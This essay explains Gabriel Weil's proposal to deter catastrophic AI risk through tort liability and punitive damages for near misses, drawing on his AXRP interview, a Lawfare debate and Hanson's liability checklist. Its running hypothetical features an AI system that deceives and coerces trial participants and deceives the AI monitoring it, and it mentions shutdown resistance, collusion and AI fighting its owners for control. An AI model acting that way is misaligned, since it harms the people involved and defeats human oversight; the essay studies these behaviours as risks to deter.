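# Gabriel Weil's proposal to use tort liability against catastrophic AI risk

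## The problem Weil wants to solve and why he chooses liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes using lawsuits to make artificial intelligence (AI) companies pay for the catastrophes they risk. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, the company behind it would compensate the victims and pay an extra award equal to the catastrophe's expected cost, which is its size multiplied by its probability. Weil argues that a company that foresees such awards would weigh the danger to everyone else before it trains or releases a system.

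Weil set out his proposal in the paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, dated 13 January 2024. He explained it to a less legal audience on 17 April 2024 in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast about research on catastrophic risk from AI. Weil teaches tort law at Touro University and previously worked in climate policy, with posts at the Climate Leadership Council and the White House Council on Environmental Quality (Institute for Law & AI, *Prof Gabriel Weil*). He told Filan that he had known the arguments about AI risk for more than a decade but had thought of it as a technical problem, and that he began working on it during a research fellowship in the summer of 2023.

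### A cost that the price leaves out

Tort law lets a person sue another for harm that is not a breach of contract. For example, a pedestrian can sue a driver who hit her. If she wins, the court normally awards compensatory damages, which cover her hospital bills, lost wages and pain. These damages aim to leave her as well off as if the accident had never happened. If the driver raced through a crowded crossing for a thrill, the court might also award punitive damages, which are additional money meant to punish him or to deter others.

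Weil is mainly interested in what drivers do before an accident. A driver who speeds saves time, while pedestrians bear much of the risk. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and so isn't reflected in the price. The same thing happens when OpenAI sells access to a model and a customer's use of it injures a stranger. Customers harmed by a product can at least switch to a rival, as Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), but the stranger has no such leverage.

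The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard account of how damages correct this. If a company spends *x* on care, an accident has probability *p(x)* and does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. A company that never pays for accidents considers only *x* and spends as little as it can. If it must pay *h* after every accident, its own expected costs become the same total, *x* + *p(x)h*. Suppose an accident would do $1 million of harm, and a $5,000 precaution would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so a company will buy it if it must pay for accidents, but not otherwise. The court needs to know only how much harm occurred, not which precaution the company should have bought.

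### A good bet for the company and a bad one for the world

On the podcast, Weil imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with it. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion, which is $30 billion more than the company's expected gain.

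The company's own expected loss is much smaller. Weil grants that its owners and staff have some reason to be careful, since they would die with everyone else. But a company worth $1 trillion that faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything would value that risk at $1 million, which is tiny compared with $50 billion.

This estimate is rough and omits both benefits and harms. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, and if this system's success brought them more than $60 billion of benefit beyond its price, the bet would be worth taking for the world too. But counting just one future generation of eight billion people would double the expected loss to $160 billion. The $10 million figure is American, and the one-in-a-million chance is an assumption. The example therefore does not prove that any actual release is a bad bet. Still, the company's calculation leaves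 out both the customers' extra benefit and the lives of strangers, including those not yet born, and Weil wants the law to correct that omission.

### Why compensation cannot repair it

Compensatory damages would be enough for any harm that the company could afford to pay for. They would not work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, or for a disaster that left survivors but no working courts. Even if the courts still worked, a million deaths at $10 million each would come to $10 trillion, more than any company could pay or any insurer would cover. Weil calls the risk of such harms "uninsurable risk."

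Bankruptcy has a perverse effect well before anyone goes bankrupt. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable and carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. If the developer must pay for whatever harm it causes, either disaster costs it everything it owns and no more, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. (Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, takes this as an argument for negligence, a form of liability from which a careful company can escape, and which therefore rewards care even when the company could never pay in full.)

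Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in this range. If he is right, companies would pay nothing for most of the risk even if courts compensated every victim who was able to sue. Readers who think the extreme outcomes are extremely unlikely will see a much smaller gap and less need for his remedy.

Weil's remedy is to collect damages before a catastrophe happens, through lawsuits over near misses. These are harms small enough for a company to pay for, caused in a way that could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when honest recruitment fails, deceives and coerces people into taking part. The injured participants can sue, and the company can pay them. But the people who released the system probably could not have been confident that the harm would be so limited. Weil would therefore have the court add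 punitive damages for the larger disaster they risked.

Part of this idea predates the debate about AI. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argued in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award such damages if, and only if, a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. To set the total award, a court would divide the harm by the probability that the wrongdoer will have to pay. If a factory's pollution does $1 million of harm and victims trace it to the factory one time in four, an award of $4 million makes the factory pay an average of $1 million each time it pollutes, which equals the harm. American courts have not adopted the rule. When Filan said that this made him nervous about Weil's plan, Weil replied that it should, since the rule's proponents were far more prestigious than he was.

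Polinsky and Shavell had in mind companies that escape liability because nobody catches them. Weil extends the principle to companies that escape because the harm is too big for them to pay for. This is a large step. The factory pays several times over for pollution that happened, and investigators can estimate from experience how often polluters get away with it. Weil would make a company pay for a catastrophe that did not happen, based on a probability that cannot be estimated from past cases. Larger damages are also not the usual remedy when injurers cannot pay. Shavell lists others, including minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal liability.

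### Liability, a tax or regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether they might never face a suit, and how much each system costs to run. Weil thinks companies developing advanced AI know far more about its risks than any agency, which favours liability. But they could not pay for a catastrophe and would never face a suit over extinction, which favours regulation. Weil proposes punitive damages to try to remove those two obstacles, so that the choice can rest on who knows more about the risk.

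Taxing the dangerous activity would also make companies take the harm it might cause into account. Weil used to campaign for a carbon tax and does not oppose such taxes in general, but he thinks they suit carbon better than AI. Carbon emissions are easy to measure, and every ton of carbon dioxide released at a given time does the same damage, whoever releases it. Emissions are also hard to trace to a particular victim, so someone harmed by a flood would have to sue practically every emitter in the world. Two AI systems of the same size, however, may carry very different risks depending on how much care went into them, so a tax on size would fall equally on careful and reckless companies. Harm done by an AI system is also easier to trace, because a particular company built that system.

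Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) supports much of this. A tax gives the right incentives only if it reflects everything that affects the expected harm, which is rarely practical, whereas liability requires only that injurers pay for harm that occurs. In his model, the state should use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for suits that nobody brings. But nobody could sue after extinction, so his model could justify a tax on the risk that worries Weil most. Weil answers that nobody can yet tell how dangerous a system is at release. If regulators could tell, he says, they could just permit or forbid the release.

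Weil makes a similar argument about regulation. Somebody has to know which safety measures work before a rule can usefully require them, and Weil told Filan that even the leading companies do not really know how to build safe systems. He wants those companies to work out how, since they have most of the expertise. A company that expected to pay for the risk might hold a system back for six months until researchers had better tools for inspecting its inner workings, and an official could hardly write that decision into a rule in advance. Filan put the opposing case that regulation makes most sense if the regulator knows what it is doing and the companies do not. Weil doubted that Congress had that knowledge. He would accept useful rules as a supplement to liability, provided that the legislation expressly preserved people's right to sue.

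In 2025 Weil added that liability can work before experts agree about the danger. This is convincing for compensatory damages, where the court looks at an injury that has already happened, but less so for punitive damages, because the jury would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which is what the experts disagree about. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate when they decide how strict to be, and must make it earlier, before they can learn from a failure how the system behaves.

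### The exchange in Lawfare

Five weeks after the podcast, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) directly challenged this ranking in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published on the legal site Lawfare. They gave tort law a real but secondary role, filling gaps until proper regulation arrives and supplementing it afterwards. They saw clear merits in tort law, because courts judge each case on its facts after the harm, and an industry finds it harder to capture the courts of many states than a single agency. But if they had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Weil (2024) replied that August in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Both sides wanted to use tort law and regulation together, but they disagreed about which should be the main one.

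Weil and his critics agree about how current law treats very large harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues observed that a company can lose no more than it has, and that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms because they consider full liability unfair. They concluded that regulation must cover what liability does not. Weil accepted their account of the problem but proposed punitive damages as the solution, so this part of the dispute depends on whether courts could calculate and impose such awards.

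The Lawfare article also argued that tort law is too slow. Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and because most claims settle first, judges get few chances to make new law. AI changes much faster. Weil agreed that judges make law too slowly, but replied that legislatures can announce the rules before the first case. He argued that companies respond to the liability they expect, so the plan could work even if no court ever awarded damages. This is a sound answer to the objection about judges, but it makes the plan depend on lawmakers acting in time, which is also the main weakness of regulation.

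They also worried about companies that misjudge the danger. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, the companies most convinced that their models are safe, rightly or wrongly, may be the most eager to release them, and the threat of damages will not restrain a company that does not believe in the risk. Filan had pressed Weil on this too. Both times, Weil answered that the law should require companies to carry insurance, which would bring a more cautious party into the decision.

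Van der Merwe and colleagues also feared that liability, especially strict liability (which applies even to a company that took reasonable care), would suppress useful innovation, since AI developers create benefits for outsiders as well as risks. Weil thought that governments should reward those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. He argued that excusing companies from paying for the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps the most dangerous projects most. He conceded that tort law cannot handle harms that courts do not treat as injuries to anyone in particular, such as political disinformation and election interference, and that other policies would have to address them.

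Weil differed most sharply from van der Merwe and colleagues over the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to limit what nuclear operators would owe after an accident. Operators had to buy insurance up to the limit, and the public carried the risk of anything worse. Van der Merwe and colleagues mentioned the Act only briefly, as an example of a legislature rewriting liability for a whole industry, but Weil treated it as a proposed model and rejected it. He wrote that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the country can safely relieve operators of the worst losses. Nobody can write such rules for the most capable AI systems, short of a worldwide ban on building them. A limit on liability would also create the same incentive as bankruptcy, since the company would pay nothing for damage above the limit. Weil therefore thinks the Price-Anderson model makes sense as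 a way to compensate victims but very little sense as a way to prevent accidents.

Neither side has changed its position much since. Weil presented the same framework at Harvard on 27 February 2026. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) lists the topics as strict liability, insurance requirements and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish his paper in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Ramakrishnan now calls regulation urgent and liability on its own partly perverse. A company that studies the dangers of its own models creates evidence for people who may later sue it, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage research that everybody else depends on. He argues that punitive damages make this worse, because a company becomes exposed to them when there is proof it knew of a danger.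 Weil's version partly avoids this problem, since he would base the award on the risk a company should have recognised, whether or not it had looked. But a jury can hardly judge what a company should have known about a danger that nobody has studied.

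## How the damages for a near miss would be calculated

In Weil's clinical-trial example, the AI system struggles to recruit people honestly because the drug is new and risky. It deceives and coerces people into joining instead of reporting the problem to the staff who oversee it. In Weil's August 2024 version, it also deceives a weaker but more trusted AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

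The company was lucky in how its system failed, because a system with broader goals might have hidden its dishonesty until it could do far more damage. This one may have aimed only to finish this trial, planned only a short way ahead, or understood little about its own situation. Weil would normally make the company pay damages for that larger risk, but he said on AXRP that a company may not have risked anything very bad if it could prove it had good grounds for confidence, such as evidence that the system's goals were narrow.

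Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, which would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would make the company pay this amount as punitive damages, divided among the participants. Each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

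### The formula

Real plaintiffs rarely suffer identical injuries, and some injuries have more to do with the risk of catastrophe than others. Weil therefore gives a formula for each plaintiff's share in a forum post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the company's conduct.
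- CP is that plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total harm, to all victims, that the company should expect to cause and could pay for.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to that plaintiff's injury.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the harms that the company could pay for.

When a company takes precautions against a smaller harm, elasticity is the percentage by which uninsurable risk falls for each 1% fall in that harm. Suppose 50 of the participants fell ill because the system lied to them. If precautions that halve this kind of harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. The other 50 fell ill because the system mixed up their doses. If precautions that halve the harm from dosing mistakes reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

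The average elasticity is 0.6. Each victim of the lying receives $20 million × 1/0.6, or about $33.3 million. Each victim of a dosing mistake receives $20 million × 0.2/0.6, or about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, so if every victim sues, elasticity changes only how they divide the money. If some do not sue, it also changes how much the company pays. The company would pay about $1.67 billion if only the 50 victims of the lying sued, but about $333 million if only the 50 victims of dosing mistakes did.

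Weil designed the formula so that a company could not save much by reducing small harms while leaving the large risk in place. Suppose the company monitors participants' symptoms more closely, so that 50 people fall ill instead of 100, but leaves the system as dishonest as before. Compensatory damages fall by $5 million. Punitive damages stay at $2 billion because N has not changed, and the remaining victims receive larger shares. If the company instead halves the chance of catastrophe, it saves $1 billion even if 100 people still fall ill.

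Weil admits that this fails if the company removes every harm someone could sue over. Going from two victims to one would save the company $100,000, but going from one to none would save more than $2 billion. The company could prevent that last lawsuit by making the system honest, or merely by training away the kinds of misbehaviour that lead to lawsuits. Weil told Filan on AXRP that he worries about this.

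### Expected harm and actual harm

These calculations set CT at $10 million, the harm the participants suffered. Weil defines CT as *expected* harm, but writes that juries could estimate it from the actual harm the system has done. He reasons that the company will presumably withdraw a system once it has misbehaved, which leaves no further harm to predict. But expected and actual harm are equal here only if the near miss was certain to happen.

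Suppose that, when the company released the system, there was a 25% chance that the trial would go wrong in this way and a 75% chance of no near miss. If the jury uses the actual harm of $10 million, the company pays $2 billion in punitive damages if the near miss happens, so its expected bill is $500 million, a quarter of the cost of the risk it took. If the jury uses the expected harm, CT is 25% of $10 million, or $2.5 million. Each plaintiff's share is then four times as large, and the total award is $8 billion. This makes the expected bill $2 billion, which is what Weil wants. He does not give these figures, but they follow from his formula. They also match Polinsky and Shavell's rule of dividing the harm by the probability that the wrongdoer will have to pay.

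The choice also affects the company's incentives. Suppose it reduces the chance of a near miss from 25% to 5% without making a catastrophe any less likely. If juries use actual harm, its expected punitive damages fall from $500 million to $100 million, so it gains a great deal from preventing only some near misses. If juries use expected harm, its expected punitive damages stay at $2 billion, because the award after a near miss rises to $40 billion. Weil's argument that companies cannot profit from removing only some of the small harms therefore depends on juries using expected harm.

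Jurors would find expected harm harder to estimate than harm that has already happened, because they would also have to consider near misses that might have happened but did not. Weil thought that CT "should also not be too difficult" to estimate, which is true of past harm. The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be.

### Whether the company could pay

Weil told Filan that, as he understood it, insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) puts the damages that insurers could feasibly cover, fully or mostly, at about $20 billion. An $8 billion award is within both limits, but a $40 billion award exceeds them. In his own paper, Weil assumed that companies could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion.

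This ceiling determines which disasters count towards N. With a $1 trillion ceiling, a company would pay for a $50 billion disaster through ordinary compensatory damages, while with a $10 billion ceiling, the punitive award would cover the risk of that disaster. On AXRP, Weil suggested that courts start with a low ceiling and raise it for any company that proves it can buy more insurance. A company with a $100 billion policy, for example, would face punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion. This sensibly leaves the burden of proof with the company, which knows its own finances.

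But the amount that a company and its insurers can pay also limits what a court can collect after a near miss. A one-in-a-million extinction risk has an expected cost of $80 billion, so a company that could pay at most $10 billion could cover the full cost of a risk no greater than one in eight million. With $1 trillion, it could cover a risk of up to one in 80,000. Both limits assume that a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance of one was 25%, the award would have to be four times as large, so the company could cover only a quarter as much risk.

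Weil accepted on the podcast that an award for a 50% risk of catastrophe would be too large to collect. He expected other cases to involve risks of one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in a million. But for extinction, even a risk of one in 1,000 would require an award of $80 trillion. His plan can therefore make a company pay in proportion to an extinction risk only when that risk is very small. Once the award exceeds what the company can pay, a near miss bankrupts it whether the risk was one in 10,000 or one in 100, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer system. The company would still have more reason to be careful than it has today, because near misses as well as catastrophes could bankrupt it.

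A proposal published by Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, on the model of the state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. Legislators could extend this to awards for near misses, which would give companies a reason to watch one another. It would also raise the limit on awards, though the whole industry together could not pay $80 trillion.

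### Estimating the risk of catastrophe

N is the hardest number to estimate because it measures a disaster that did not happen. Weil suggests starting with model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and tends to do. Evaluators would list the ways the system might cause a catastrophe and estimate two probabilities for each: that the system is capable of it, and that a capable system would do it. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a system can design a deadly virus and a 2% chance that it would do so if it could, the probability of that catastrophe is 0.2%. If the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $2 billion.

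The evaluators would add up the results for all the catastrophes on their list. Weil calls the sum a lower bound, because the evaluators might have missed some catastrophes. He would also have them look for more general signs of danger, including attempts to gain power, resistance to being shut down and collusion with other AI systems. He suggests that METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, could do this work.

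Such tests are poor at measuring very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, explains that current techniques look for inputs that make a system behave catastrophically. There are far too many possible inputs to search them all, so a search that finds nothing does not show that the system is safe. The Center is working on methods that do not depend on finding such an input. Until they succeed, an evaluator can give evidence that a system is capable of causing extinction, but can hardly tell a jury whether the chance is one in a thousand, which would mean an award of $80 trillion, or one in a million, which would mean $80 billion.

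The jury would also have to judge the risk as it stood when the company trained or released the system. Under Weil's test, the jury would ask what risk a reasonable person would have estimated with the information that the company had or should have had. He excludes hindsight because a near miss makes it more likely that the system was dangerous all along, but less likely that it will ever cause a catastrophe, since the company will probably recall it.

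Weil is not entirely consistent about how much jurors may learn from the near miss. In a passage from his paper quoted in his forum post, he allows evaluators to use it when choosing which catastrophes to study, but not when estimating how likely those catastrophes were. On AXRP he was less strict and said that the failure could reveal what the company knew or should have known. The advantage Weil claims for juries over regulators also depends on jurors having seen how the system failed, and his own test takes away part of that advantage. The jury can hold the system's lying against the company if an ordinary test before release would have exposed it, but has to ignore what the failure revealed if no test available at the time could have done so.

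### Whether juries would guess

At trial, each side would bring its own experts. The company's expert might testify that the failure was minor and had little to do with catastrophe, and the plaintiffs' expert would say the opposite. The jury would decide whom to believe and set the damages. A judge could overturn that amount only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. Filan worried that such deep disagreement among experts would leave jurors guessing.

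Weil replied that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, which nobody can measure, and that their estimates of N do not have to be exact. A company decides whether to release a system before it knows which jury it will face, so the average award is what matters to it. If half of all juries put the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.1% and the other half put it at 0.3%, the first half will award $1 billion and the second half $3 billion. The average is $2 billion, the same as if every jury had correctly chosen 0.2%.

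This works only if the errors cancel out, and there are reasons to think they would not. Estimates of the risk from AI often differ by a factor of ten or more. Suppose that half of juries estimate the risk at 0.02%, which is ten times too low, and half at 2%, which is ten times too high. The average award is then $10.1 billion, about five times too much. If the company can pay only $5 billion, the average payment falls to $2.6 billion.

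Juries may also base damages on the wrong facts. Ramakrishnan observes that the size of punitive damages generally depends on how badly the judge and jury think the defendant behaved. A company whose staff joked about safety in their emails might therefore pay more than a company that took the same risk but whose staff were more polite. Weil's reply shows that the plan could still work if juries calculated damages carelessly, but not if they consistently punished companies for offensive behavior rather than for the risk they took.

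### Hanson's checklist

Robin Hanson, an economist, had already proposed a rule that does not ask anyone to estimate the probability of catastrophe. In *Foom Liability* he considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people and wanted a policy that would make sense whether the risk was high or low. He reasoned that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, so making companies pay more for closer misses would also discourage the worst outcome. His formula is:

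D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

D is the damages the company owes, and H is the harm to the victims. M and F are fixed numbers that policymakers would choose, with M above zero and F above one. The exponent *k*, which Hanson writes as N, is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived people, was negligently monitored by its owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

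Suppose policymakers set M at $10 million and F at 5. The system in the clinical trial acted as an agent and deceived people, so *k* is at least 2, and the company owes at least $20 million × 25, or $500 million. If the jury decides that the system also had a wide scope of tasks and that its owners monitored it negligently, *k* is 4 and the company owes $12.5 billion.

This example supports Weil's criticism of the checklist. He told Filan that many of the conditions do not have yes-or-no answers, so juries would keep much of the discretion Hanson wanted to take away. He also found Hanson's formula fairly arbitrary and saw no good reason to give every condition the same weight. His own formula bases damages directly on the risk the company took, although its numbers are harder to estimate.

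As a compromise, Filan suggested that researchers spend a year looking for a simple rule that would come close to Weil's results and leave juries little to decide. The damages would be somewhat less accurate, but companies could predict them. Weil thought this would be very valuable. He doubted that judges would impose such a rule, but an expert could explain it to a jury, or a legislature could write it into a statute. He did not think anyone yet knew enough to write a good one, and he warned against anything as crude as a mandatory minimum prison sentence, which treats very different cases the same way.

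A simple rule, such as a checklist, might be worth having even if it were less accurate. Weil's plan relies on companies responding to the damages they expect to pay, and a company cannot respond to small differences in risk if it has no idea how a jury will treat them. But a checklist would also show companies which conditions to avoid, so they might change the listed features without reducing the danger.

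### Who should receive the award

In the clinical trial, each participant would receive punitive damages worth 200 times the value of their injury. Awards that large might lead some people to seek out or exaggerate a small injury from an AI system, and then argue that it could have been a catastrophe.

Weil said on AXRP that under one proposal in his paper, plaintiffs might not receive all of the punitive damages. This would not weaken companies' incentive, which depends on how much they pay, not on who receives it. In June 2024, Hanson added a similar idea to his own proposal, in which victims would receive a limited payment and the rest would go to a much more diffuse recipient.

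The victims would still need to receive enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Proving the risk of a catastrophe would take expensive experts, and a person with a $100,000 injury might not sue if that was all she could recover. If the participants kept 5% of the $2 billion, each would receive $1 million, and the other $1.9 billion could go elsewhere, such as to AI safety research. That would greatly reduce the temptation to get hurt on purpose, but $1 million is still ten times the harm. A court would also have to decide whether the AI system or the plaintiff had caused the injury.

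## What courts and legislatures would have to change

Under present law, no American court could make a company pay the clinical-trial participants $2 billion. The participants would first have to prove that the company was liable and could have foreseen this kind of harm. To get punitive damages, they would have to meet a much stricter standard, and the Constitution would then limit the amount. Most of these rules are state law. Judges made many of them and can change them, and state legislatures can override the judges by statute. Weil told Filan on AXRP that some of the changes he wants are small and that at least one is very big.

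### Making the company liable

The participants could sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries. If nobody knows how to build a system that reliably tells the truth, they may be unable to name one. Their chances would be better if the company had skipped a precaution that its rivals routinely take, for example if Meta had skipped a safety measure that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. Ignoring official government guidelines would also be evidence of negligence, and breaking a binding regulation would establish it automatically.

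In negligence cases, courts do not treat declining to build a system as a reasonable precaution. Weil compares this to a case in which an SUV driver hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver should have used a lighter car. He expects courts likewise to ask whether an AI company followed well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system, which is the decision he most wants to influence.

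Product liability has much the same problem, although lawyers often call it strict. It is strict only for manufacturing defects, where an item leaves the factory different from its design. The AI equivalent would be shipping a model with the wrong weights (the numbers it learned in training), which is not what worries Weil. For a design defect, the participants would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. A claim over poor warnings might succeed, but warnings would not make the system safe. Product liability also applies only to commercial sellers, so it would not cover a company that ran the trial with a system it had built for its own use.

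Weil would instead have courts treat the training and deployment of some AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. As he explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand has to pay however careful he was, and the developers of these AI systems would be liable in the same way. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many judges follow, the activity must be uncommon and must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, since training it takes so much computing power. He thinks it meets the second too, but expects controversy, and in his paper he calls treating any software project this way "a substantial doctrinal innovation."

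A judge, not a jury, would decide this question. On AXRP, Weil called it a relatively modest request, because courts would only be adding an activity to an existing category. He thought they were unlikely to do so unless someone persuaded them that AI was dangerous, but he was mildly optimistic that this could be done. A state legislature could also require courts to make the change.

Several companies are often involved, as when one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. The judge would decide which of them had done something abnormally dangerous. Those companies would be strictly liable, while the others would be liable only if negligent. In most states, the victims could collect the full amount from any liable company, which could then sue the others for their shares.

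### Foreseeing the harm

Suppose a driver cuts you off and delays you by 30 seconds, and two miles later another car hits you. Without the delay, you would have missed the second car, but the first driver isn't liable for the collision because he could not have foreseen it. A court would apply the same rule to the clinical trial.

To be held liable, a company needs to have foreseen only the general type of harm, not exactly how it would happen. The result therefore depends on how broadly the judge describes the harm. Any AI executive can foresee that a system might hurt people while pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, but hardly anyone would foresee that it would coerce patients into a drug trial and deceive the AI system monitoring it. Weil wants judges to use the broad description. He did not think this was a huge change, but there is no single precedent to overturn, and he expected results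 to vary from case to case.

Even a broad description has limits. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model for anyone to download, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that hurts someone. He does not think a court could plausibly hold Meta liable for the injury.

### The value of a life to the person who loses it

If a participant died, her family could bring two kinds of lawsuit. Her estate could claim whatever she could have claimed just before her death, including hospital bills, pain and lost wages. Close relatives could claim for their own losses, such as the income or care she would have given them. In almost every state, neither lawsuit covers what her life was worth to her.

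Taken literally, this rule would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, because nobody would have hospital bills or feel pain, and no relatives would be left to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that any court that accepted the rest of his plan would reach that result. But he expects most of the harm from AI to consist of deaths, so the rule would also set damages too low for smaller disasters.

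Weil wants wrongful-death damages to include the value of life to the person who died, and suggests using regulators' figure of about $10 million. He thinks this is not a huge change but would need legislation, since wrongful-death lawsuits exist only because legislatures created them. Filan suggests that juries could count the lost lives when setting punitive damages, even if ordinary damages ignored them. Weil agrees that courts could allow this on their own if they stopped treating punitive damages strictly as an advance on future compensation.

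### Punitive damages

To win punitive damages, plaintiffs would have to prove malice or recklessness. Weil described this as conduct so bad that even "a normal unreasonable person" would have avoided it. A company that tested its system and honestly thought it safe would usually not owe punitive damages.

Weil would drop this requirement, since ordinary damages can be too low to deter a company whatever its state of mind. But many people believe that punitive damages express society's disapproval, and on that view it makes little sense to punish a careful company. He suspected that courts had not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's rule partly because of this view and partly because judges tend to follow precedent. When Filan asked whether criminal law had anything similar, Weil pointed out that attempted murder carries a longer sentence than an assault that does the same injury. The comparison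 only partly supports his plan, because attempted murder requires an intent to kill.

There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). Judges would have to drop the recklessness requirement for every kind of defendant, whereas they could adopt strict liability for AI alone.

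The constitutional limit on punitive damages comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell caused a car crash that killed one man and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled the claims for $50,000. It told Campbell that his assets were safe, went to trial and lost. State Farm eventually paid the full judgment of $185,849, but Campbell and his wife sued it for fraud and emotional distress. They won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages.

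The Court struck down the punitive award by six votes to three. It set no fixed maximum, but said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional and that even four times might be close to the line. When compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages might be limited to an equal amount. Weil's award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensatory damages, a higher ratio than the one the Court rejected.

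| Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages | Punitive damages for each participant | Total for 100 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1 (Weil's example) | $20 million | $2 billion |
| 145 to 1 (struck down in *State Farm*) | $14.5 million | $1.45 billion |
| 9 to 1 | $900,000 | $90 million |
| 4 to 1 | $400,000 | $40 million |
| 1 to 1 | $100,000 | $10 million |

If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensatory damages, the company would pay less than a twentieth of the expected cost of the catastrophe it risked. If the near miss had only a 25% chance of happening, Weil's formula would require a punitive award of $8 billion, or 800 times compensatory damages.

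Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. The Court left room for them when an especially outrageous act does little economic damage, and it treats physical injury and deceit as more serious than financial loss. The participants were physically injured because of deceit, though the AI system did the deceiving. This might justify a ratio somewhat above nine to one, but 200 to one would be far beyond that, especially since $10 million in compensation is already substantial.

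The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning is a bigger problem for Weil than its numerical guidelines. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by saying that State Farm would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, which is close to Polinsky and Shavell's argument. The Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. It also barred courts from using punitive damages to judge "other parties' hypothetical claims." Almost all of Weil's $2 billion is for harm that could have happened to people who were never hurt and are not in court.

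The Court does let judges consider potential harm to the plaintiff. If the catastrophe would have killed the participants along with many other people, each participant could argue that she nearly lost a life worth $10 million, which would make a $20 million award only twice the potential harm. But if the judge multiplied the $10 million by the 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the potential harm would add only $20,000 to her $100,000 injury.

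Weil thought it pretty unlikely that state courts and the Supreme Court would both make the changes his proposal needs. He hoped a statute would help, because due process requires fair warning of a penalty and a statute would give companies that warning. Fair warning would address only part of *State Farm*. A state can drop its own recklessness rule, but it cannot overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution, so a company that knew exactly what it might owe could still object that it was paying for strangers' hypothetical injuries.

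### Why Weil expects to need legislation

Weil conceded in Lawfare that courts make law too slowly, and they also cannot create the insurance requirement he wants. He still thinks injured people should argue for his plan in court, because a win in one state would be valuable and a loss might persuade legislators to act.

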